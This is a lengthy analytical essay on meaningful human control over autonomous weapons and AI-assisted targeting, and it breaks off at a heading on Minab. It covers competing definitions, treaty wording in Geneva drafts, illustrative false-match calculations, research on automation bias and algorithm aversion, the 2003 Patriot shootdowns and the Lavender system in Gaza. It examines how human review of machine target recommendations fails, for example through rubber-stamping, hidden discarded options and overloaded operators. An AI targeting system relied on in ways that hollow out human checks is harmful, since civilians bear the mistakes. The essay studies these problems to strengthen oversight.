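Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Article 36 (2015) likewise insisted that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

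Giving the operator a video screen helps only if the operator uses it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, distinguishes four ways of choosing a target. A person may deliberate before every use of force, pick from a list that software provides, approve a target that software has selected, or have only a veto while the weapon attacks. If the person picking from the list or approving the selection accepts the machine's calculation without scrutiny, the report treats the result as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

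A sentence in a Geneva draft of July 2024 counted weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. Article 36 (2024) supported this as a way to close a loophole. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS omits that sentence and describes weapons that work "without intervention by a human operator". A government could therefore argue that one careless click per target is an intervention, and that its weapon falls outside the rules.

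### Conditions drawn from existing weapons

To find out how much a person needs to know, Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and sees only what sensors and computers show. A pilot bombing a planned target relies on lawyers and staff officers who chose it earlier. The crew of an automatic ship-defence gun decides when to switch it on and off. None of these people has complete information, but Horowitz and Scharre think they all exercise meaningful control.

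"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer", a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, concludes that meaningful human control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators are trained, so that they can control it effectively. For example, an officer who sends a drone to find a missile launcher in farmland would have to know roughly who else is on that land and how often the software mistakes a grain lorry for a launcher.

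The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a stricter test in 2014. The test required full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, the ability to react to any change and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argue that a test most accepted weapons fail is of little use for identifying what is new in autonomous ones.

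They are right about full awareness, but their comparison to a thrown rock is weaker. The thrower picks the target and the rock lands a moment later, whereas a drone that searches for four hours may strike a target nobody picked, in a place that has changed since launch. The longer the gap between the last human decision and the explosion, the stronger the case for being able to abort. Taking present practice as the standard also makes it hard to judge any of it unacceptable.

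Horowitz and Scharre also identify a disagreement about why meaningful control matters, which no list of conditions settles. Some people see it as a way to make sure that attacks comply with the law of war, so a weapon that complied reliably without an operator would not need one. Others see it as a separate requirement, so a weapon without it would be unlawful even if its attacks met every other legal rule. Horowitz and Scharre lean towards compliance with existing law, but accept that any useful definition must also address accountability, moral responsibility and the danger that a malfunctioning weapon attacks many wrong targets.

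### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven base their account of control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug may cause harm without meeting this standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to a system of people, software and weapons, and derive two conditions for control.

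One proposed condition for meaningful human control, called tracking, is that the arrangement must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and would still do so if the circumstances were different. Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy a launcher, and the drone finds it in an empty field and destroys it. Whether the officer was in control depends on what the drone would have done if children had been standing next to the launcher. If it would have attacked anyway, the officer was not in control, and the good result was luck.

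Software can also be right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. Most of the wolf pictures had snow, so the program would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone trained mainly on pictures of launchers parked under trees might likewise have learned to detect trees.

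The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. A person can then be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of steering when the crash happens, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

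On this theory, the operator in the light bulb case lacks meaningful control because the operator's reasons make no difference to the shot. The operator causes it, but the bulb would light up just the same if the target were a school. The theory also implies that the person in control need not be near the attack in time or place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a commander could in principle control a weapon that nobody supervises, whereas some scholars hold that an operator must always decide shortly before each attack.

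Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders were ready to exercise meaningful control over autonomous weapons. A general would have to understand the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the law where it is deployed, its vulnerability to tampering and the staff's capacity to switch it off. Regulations can name the general as the responsible person without ensuring that the general understands any of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also thought that the robots of the time could not respond to the relevant moral reasons in places where fighters and civilians mix.

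The theory is more useful for diagnosing failures than for certifying weapons. It does not specify whose reasons count when the operator and the general disagree. A weapon could also track its commander's reasons perfectly while the commander committed a massacre. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this possibility because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They also do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, so a weapons tester would still need a threshold from another source.

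### Limits on the weapon, the setting and the operator's role

Boulanin and colleagues want to restrict autonomous weapons enough that users can be reasonably certain of their effects and that each attack reflects the user's judgement and intent. They group the measures for doing this into three kinds.

Limits on the weapon cover what it may attack, where, for how long and with how much explosive. They include fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon return, shut down or destroy itself if it leaves its area or malfunctions. The type of target matters because a warship keeps its military status, but a bridge or a house may stop being a lawful target as soon as the enemy stops using it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and then returns to carrying passengers. The ICRC therefore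 wants to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars.

Limits on the setting in which an autonomous weapon operates keep civilians away from it. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone, and an army can put up barriers and signs and broadcast warnings by loudspeaker. Armed forces already take such steps with sea mines and anti-vehicle mines. These steps are much harder to take in a town, and the user must still judge whether the attack is lawful.

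The remaining measures concern how the operator and the machine interact. An operator supervising a weapon needs a working link to it, a display that shows what is happening around the target, and enough time to step in. Delays between the operator's decision and the weapon's response range from milliseconds to minutes, and with a delay of minutes, a veto would come too late to stop a drone already in its dive.

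If one kind of measure fails, the others have to compensate. A ship's crew has no time to assess each missile in a salvo, so it needs a weapon with a narrow target profile and clear sea around the ship. An enemy may jam the link to a drone, which makes tight limits on its targets and a reliable fail-safe more important. When the targets are people, limits on the weapon and the setting are unlikely to be enough, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. Boulanin and colleagues expect attacks on people to require greater control through human–machine interaction in all circumstances. They found no combination that suits every attack, but think most attacks would need all three kinds of measure.

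### A search in numbers

A simple calculation shows how these limits work. All of its figures are invented for illustration. A loitering munition searches 10 square kilometres for a missile launcher. Each square kilometre contains 3 civilian trucks, and the software has a 2% chance of mistaking any one of them for the launcher. The expected number of false matches is

10 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.6.

If the officer limits the search to 1 square kilometre, the munition passes over 3 trucks instead of 30, and the expected number of false matches falls to 0.06. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match falls from about 45% to about 6%.

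These numbers describe a single moment. If the munition keeps circling, new trucks drive in. Suppose 15 enter the large area every hour and 5 enter the small one. The small area receives a third as many trucks, rather than a tenth, because trucks enter across the boundary, and the boundary shrinks proportionally less than the area does.

| Search | Civilian trucks exposed | Expected false matches |
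|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km, one moment | 30 | 0.6 |
| 1 sq km, one moment | 3 | 0.06 |
| 10 sq km, four hours | 30 + 60 = 90 | 1.8 |
| 1 sq km, four hours | 3 + 20 = 23 | 0.46 |

After four hours, the small search is nearly as dangerous as the large one was at the start, so a limit on area does much less without a limit on time. Errors can also accumulate over time even when no traffic enters. If the 2% applied to each look rather than to each truck, and the looks were independent, ten looks at the same truck would give an 18% chance of a false match.

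A munition with one explosive charge can attack only once and would dive at the first match, so for a single drone the figure of 1.8 trucks means that a mistake is likely unless it finds the launcher first. For a weapon that carries several charges, a cap on the number of attacks would limit the damage.

The other kinds of limit affect the same calculation. Closing the roads reduces the number of trucks. A stricter target profile reduces the 2%, though the software will probably also miss more real launchers. An operator who correctly rejects nine out of ten false matches would cut 0.6 to 0.06, as much as shrinking the area did, while one who rejects half would cut it only to 0.3. The share of mistakes that operators catch in practice therefore matters as much as any property of the weapon.

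Tighter limits also reduce the chance of finding the target. If the launcher could be anywhere in the 10 square kilometres, searching only one square kilometre gives a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Searching all ten in turn brings the expected number of false matches back to 0.6, unless somebody checks each square for civilian traffic before the munition enters it. The officer gains most from a small search area when other intelligence already shows roughly where the launcher is.

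The calculation cannot show whether the attack is lawful because, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, nobody can fix the relation between civilian harm and military advantage numerically. But an officer who has never seen figures like these has little basis for claiming to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects.

The 2% may also be wrong, since testers may have measured it in daylight and on another country's trucks. Errors also tend to cluster, so if the software mistakes one milk tanker for a launcher, it may mistake every tanker on its way to the same dairy.

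### What the rival wordings would allow

Article 36 itself has said that the word "meaningful" matters less than the idea, and that "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement or involvement can refer to much the same thing. Governments still argue over the words because each leaves them a different amount of freedom.

| Wording | What it asks of a person | What it could still allow |
|---|---|---|
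| Meaningful human control over individual attacks (Article 36) | Adequate information, a positive action and accountability for each attack | A short search of empty farmland for one launcher |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force (United States) | Judgement at a level that suits the weapon and its use | A long unsupervised search, if commanders judge it appropriate beforehand |
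| Context-appropriate human involvement (Britain) | Some part in identifying, selecting and attacking targets | Perhaps a weapon whose user only sets its parameters |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (Geneva draft) | Judgement, plus practical limits on the weapon's effects | An unsupervised weapon with limits on its targets, area, duration and number of attacks |

A commander can finish exercising "judgement" before launch, whereas "control" suggests that the person can also shape what happens afterwards, if only through limits built into the weapon. The American standard is stricter than its wording suggests, because the directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators, time limits and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, as Horowitz and Scharre note. Those requirements make the weapon more dependable, but they do not specify how much a person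 must know about a particular attack.

"Involvement" is the weakest of the three nouns because it covers both the programmer who wrote the target profile and the officer who drew a box on the map. The British policy still treats weapons that lack context-appropriate involvement as unacceptable. In *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed this as recognition that there is a limit, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

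The Geneva draft of December 2025 puts most of its substance in a list of measures under the phrase. Besides setting the limits shown in the table, states should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of that "and/or", control in this draft does not require a human on the loop, and a drone with no radio link could comply if it blew itself up after thirty minutes.

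At the March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this wording would not protect civilians. Good faith depends on what a person honestly believes, so an officer who sincerely trusted bad software would satisfy the American proposal even with no practical way to limit what the weapon did.

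Word order also became an issue when a later version of the Geneva text referred to "control and human judgment", which a reader could take to include control by software. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for "human" to apply to both "control" and "judgment". It had told the same negotiators in January that the characterisation matters more than the specific term.

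### Whether the phrase is too vague to be law

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Everyone could support it while disagreeing about what "meaningful" means, and a treaty using the phrase might seem to solve problems it left unresolved. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, see some value in this ambiguity because it keeps governments talking, but think the phrase still needs content.

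Defenders can reply that the law of war already relies on vague words. The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", and Article 36 observed in 2013 that nobody can say at what point harm becomes excessive. Lawyers and governments disagree about what to count as harm or advantage and how to treat uncertainty. In Article 36's view, the rule still works as law because people apply, debate and refine it over time.

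The reply shows that vagueness alone does not disqualify a legal standard, but not that "meaningful" is as usable as "excessive" is in the proportionality rule. That rule requires a commander to compare expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and armed forces train people to make that comparison. "Meaningful" does not name anything to compare. Proportionality also governs a decision about one attack, whereas engineers have to build the means of control into a weapon years before anyone uses it, so they need to know by then whether it must have a video link.

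Some delegations also object that "human control" is not a term in existing law. According to Varella, Pakistan answered in March 2026 that the test should be whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words have appeared before. That answer is reasonable, since states negotiate treaties partly to create new rules.

More specific criteria would remove much of the vagueness. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, proposes judging control by time, geography and discernment. The Geneva list names similar factors but sets no figures, and universal figures would be hard to choose. A limit of 10 square kilometres and one hour might be needlessly strict over open ocean and far too loose over a market town.

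## How a person reviews a machine's target recommendation

Requiring an operator to approve every strike prevents mistaken attacks only if the operator notices the mistakes. Suppose software scanning drone video of farmland marks a vehicle as a missile launcher and prompts an operator to approve an attack. If the vehicle is a grain lorry, the operator's chance of finding out depends on what the screen shows, what other evidence is available, how much time the operator has and what happens to operators who refuse.

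### What the operator sees

The operator might see a still picture with a box around the vehicle, the label "launcher", a map position and a confidence score of 94%. The operator can't tell from these whether the picture is two hours old or whether a farmhouse is just outside the frame. The score comes from the same software that chose the vehicle, so it doesn't independently confirm the choice. It also means little unless testers have checked how often a score of 94% is right in similar terrain.

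The operator doesn't see what the software discarded, either. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, calls this the "triage trap". The software narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice, whereas in ordinary automation bias the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software finds twelve vehicles and forwards three, the operator can reject any of the three but won't see that the real launcher was among the other nine.

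### A day with 1,000 targets

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours. (The figures in this example and the next are illustrative.) A single review team working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams working in parallel would have 14.4 minutes for each. This volume is realistic, since at the peak rate that The Cipher Brief gives for Ukraine's Avengers software, a new target appears about every 50 seconds.

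Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on the check. Comparing a picture with a target profile may take one minute. Sending another drone to look at the site may take 20, and doing that for all 1,000 targets would keep 14 teams busy around the clock. Extra teams save time only on work that can be divided among them. If one commander has to approve every strike, that commander still has 86 seconds per target.

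Reviewers can save time by sorting the targets. If the ten teams spent one minute on each of 800 easy targets, they would have 68 minutes for each of the other 200. But somebody has to decide which targets are easy, and if the teams sort by the software's confidence score, they will spend the least time on errors with high scores.

Armed forces also adopt this software partly to save staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recounts how a US Army corps used the Maven software to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, which leaves far fewer people who might notice something odd. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not say how long humans would have to decide. At a hearing in Washington that September,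 critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

An article in War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, predicts that overloaded decision-makers will bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI or change the system's settings without permission. Civilian users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, behaved similarly when time was short, putting finishing the task ahead of understanding the output. Some kept interacting with the AI without thinking much about the content, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less carefully. A log of an operator opening every image is therefore weak evidence that the operator reviewed the targets.

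### Errors that the reviewer shares with the machine

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers with fresh video and reports from people on the ground might catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 20 wrong targets. Reviewers who look up each target in the same faulty records the software used might catch only 10%, which leaves 45.

| Review | Errors caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
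| None | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer with separate evidence, who catches 60% | 30 | 20 |
| One reviewer with the same faulty records, who catches 10% | 5 | 45 |
| Two reviewers, each with their own separate evidence | 42 | 8 |
| Two reviewers with the same faulty records | 5 or a few more | Up to 45 |

A review helps only to the extent that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. A second reviewer cuts the remaining errors from 20 to 8 if the two reviewers miss different things, but adds almost nothing if both rely on the same records. Extra time doesn't solve this, because someone who spends an hour studying an out-of-date database entry will still believe that the building is a barracks.

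A reviewer's overall accuracy can also mislead. A reviewer who approves everything is right on 950 of the 1,000 targets but catches none of the machine's mistakes. The relevant figure is the share of the machine's mistakes that the reviewer catches.

Seeing the machine's answer first can keep a reviewer from judging independently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully help on those it had got wrong, where they needed help most. This imbalance did not appear when participants answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. An operator who sees a box labelled "launcher" before looking at the vehicle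 is in a similar position, although the experiment did not use military tasks.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a CNN report that, during the 2026 war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. The public account doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI or who found the mistake. But an officer who had only the analyst's report could not have found it by reading more carefully. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

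Reviewers can also reject correct targets, some of which may be launchers that later fire at a city. If the reviewers who catch 30 wrong targets also reject 10% of the 950 correct ones, they lose 95 real targets, about three for every mistake they prevent.

### What refusing costs the operator

An operator may be able to approve a target with one click, while refusing it may mean writing down a reason, holding up a strike and explaining the delay to a superior. If the operator refuses and the target turns out to be a launcher that later fires, everyone will know who refused the strike. If the operator approves and the strike hits a lorry, the operator can point to the software's 94% confidence score.

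An unsure operator might prefer to reject a recommendation, since studies have repeatedly found that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. Whether operators tend to reject recommendations or defer to the machine probably depends on the organisation. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and the criteria for evaluating staff determine whether people treat judgement as an obligation or a hindrance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes automation bias to organisations and technical design as well as to individual users.

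An operator should often answer "I don't know", because that answer should lead to another look. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people became less willing to give that answer once they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The experiments deliberately used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect may differ with a system that is usually right. Still, the result is worrying for targeting, where the law requires attackers to take doubt seriously. With AI advice, an operator may no longer feel the doubt that would have led them to request a second drone pass.

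### Whether people trust machine advice too much or too little

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether reviewers defer to the machine, though many critics of military AI assume they will. Some of the best evidence points instead to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants each saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25%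 for those with a little more background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

Switching is sometimes reasonable, though. In the untimed practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the 25% partly reflects how hard the task was for amateurs.

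In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%.

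Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These rates may overstate aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516 of them for cadets. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with any AI advice at all. If the 516 include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, many participants counted as rejecting good advice had no reason to change their answer. This problem does not remove the gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice, which may be larger than reported because the cadets probably had more correct first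 answers to abandon.

The cadets were also student volunteers looking at still pictures, with no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues did not test for errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alert. They suspect that military training caused the difference, but acknowledge that their comparison can't prove it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides stronger evidence of aversion. Researchers including Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. One of the researchers writes for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants approved strikes more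 readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. He adds that writers on targeting often assert automation bias without evidence.

This is the most relevant experiment so far, since it tested soldiers with a realistic copy of a real tool. But the soldiers may not have been wrong to hesitate. Under the law, they should hesitate before a strike that would kill many civilians, and their hesitation was a bias only if the system deserved as much trust as the officers did. Participants in an experiment also don't have a queue of hundreds of targets and a commander waiting.

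In other simulations, people deferred to the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a difficult visual task. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

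Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake. Where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found underreliance on AI to be more common than overreliance, and a study of judges who ignored helpful advice about bail.

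Part of the disagreement may come from how long people have used a system. Most experiments last minutes, and people tend to be suspicious of advice from an unfamiliar source. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) found that people relied more over time on AI that gave direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review showing that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

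Better software can therefore reduce the errors left after review by less than it reduces its own errors. In the example with 1,000 targets, suppose an upgrade cuts the wrong nominations from 50 to 20, but reviewers catch only 10% of them instead of 60% because they now rarely see a mistake. The number of wrong targets left after review then falls only from 20 to 18.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

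The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working with the system as a psychologist. A human is in the loop when the Patriot runs in semi-automatic mode, but only on the loop, able to stop an attack, when it runs in automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

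The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

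Every part of the review failed. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending jet could meet them. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them identify the aircraft. If they believed the display, they also had to consider that they might be killed if they waited. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

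The one apparent check was a coded radio signal that a device on friendly aircraft answers. The Tornado gave no answer, probably because its device had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot software had already counted the missing answer as a sign of a hostile missile, so the silence could not independently confirm the label on the screen, although it appeared to.

A short delay in firing could have saved the Tornado's crew. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

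After the first shootdown, commanders added a human step. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F/A-18.

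The second look was a real human decision, and the system could not fire without it, but the officer was mistaken about what he was deciding. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not calling off the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, and he concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also doubts that any crew can stay alert through what one general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

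The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and that every engagement was almost certainly successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If a system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot's major actions.

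After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. He sees too little trust in automation and too much as two sides of the same problem, and supports highly automated defence against large salvos that would overwhelm human operators.

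### Whether reviewers need to understand the model

The Patriot's rules were written down, so investigators could identify which ones were too broad. A modern image-recognition model learns from examples instead, and even its engineers usually cannot say why it labelled a particular vehicle a launcher. Some critics conclude that an operator's approval of its output is meaningless, because nobody understands the reasoning behind it. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* contends that AI reaches its verdict "faster than anyone can question it or even understand its reasoning". The article argues that armed forces should redesign oversight because the present kind cannot work at machine speed.

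People sensibly rely on many things they can't explain. A commander can't examine how a scout's brain recognised a launcher behind a barn, and few soldiers could explain how their radar processes a signal. The commander needs to know how often such reports are right in similar conditions and whether anything else supports this one. An operator with a clear, recent picture of a vehicle can see that it is a grain lorry without knowing anything about the neural network that classified it as a launcher.

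The software's explanations are not a reliable substitute for this kind of evidence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the Israeli experiments, adding explanations made soldiers less averse to the system, which is an improvement only if its recommendations are good. Spatola notes research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and users have a reason to make the effort.

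The reply depends heavily on the testing, however. The West Point cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when Kahn and colleagues told them that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to its accuracy. Users who rely on test results need somebody to make sure that the results are true and apply where they are fighting.

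Test results often do not carry over to unfamiliar conditions, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a model can give confident but wrong answers there. An enemy will also try to create such conditions, for example by building decoys or disguising launchers as lorries. Some insight into the model is useful here, mainly to testers, since an operator with 86 seconds could do little with it. If testers discover that the model has learned to look for trees rather than launchers, they can predict, before anyone sends it to a treeless valley, that it will fail there.

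The argument from opacity is strongest when software infers something that an image can't confirm, such as a man's membership in an armed group based on his phone contacts. Testers may have no reliable record of who belonged to the group, so they can't measure the error rate properly, and the reviewer may have only the data that the software used. In that case, the reviewer's approval adds very little protection against mistakes. It can add a great deal when the target is a vehicle in an open field, the reviewer has a recent image, and the model has been tested on similar terrain, even if nobody can explain how the model works.

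## Human-approved strikes in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved attacks on people whom a program had marked as militants. In Iran, American commanders approved a missile strike on a building that turned out to be a primary school. The officers in Gaza had the harder judgment to make, because no photograph can show whether a man belongs to an armed group, whereas the school had a football pitch that was visible in satellite images.

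### Lavender and the 20-second check

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark Gazans as suspects for assassination. The system was meant to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. According to the article, the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes. Progressive Hub, which reproduces part of the article, identifies the sources as six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI that generated targets.

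A person still had to authorise each bombing. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source says staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". They normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to check that the target was a man. The army did not require them to find out why Lavender had marked him or to look at the raw intelligence. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) puts Lavender's error rate at 10%.

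If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Giving every name 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one analyst. The check would catch very few errors, since it could remove women from the list but not men whom Lavender had mistaken for fighters.

The Israeli military disputed this account. Its spokesperson told Abraham that it did not use AI to mark people as targets, that its tools only assisted officers and that an analyst had to examine each target independently. The military told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack.

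Other evidence makes the first part of the denial hard to accept as stated. In a February 2023 talk, which the Guardian reported on after Abraham's article appeared, a data-science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning in 2021 to find new Hamas suspects by their similarity to known ones. He said that people made the decisions. The National's investigation found that Israeli strikes had repeatedly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas, but this doesn't show that Lavender had chosen them. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the error rate still rest mainly on anonymous accounts, and nobody outside the army can check them without its records.

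If the officers' account is right, the software picked the wrong people in some cases, and the army did not require anyone to check for these errors. An analyst with an hour and the raw intelligence would presumably have caught some of them, such as the selection of a man who had acquired a fighter's old phone. Other cases would have stayed doubtful however long the analyst spent. Allowing officers to bomb from the list without a real check was also a human decision, and it probably mattered more than any of the 20-second approvals.

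### The record of the building in Minab

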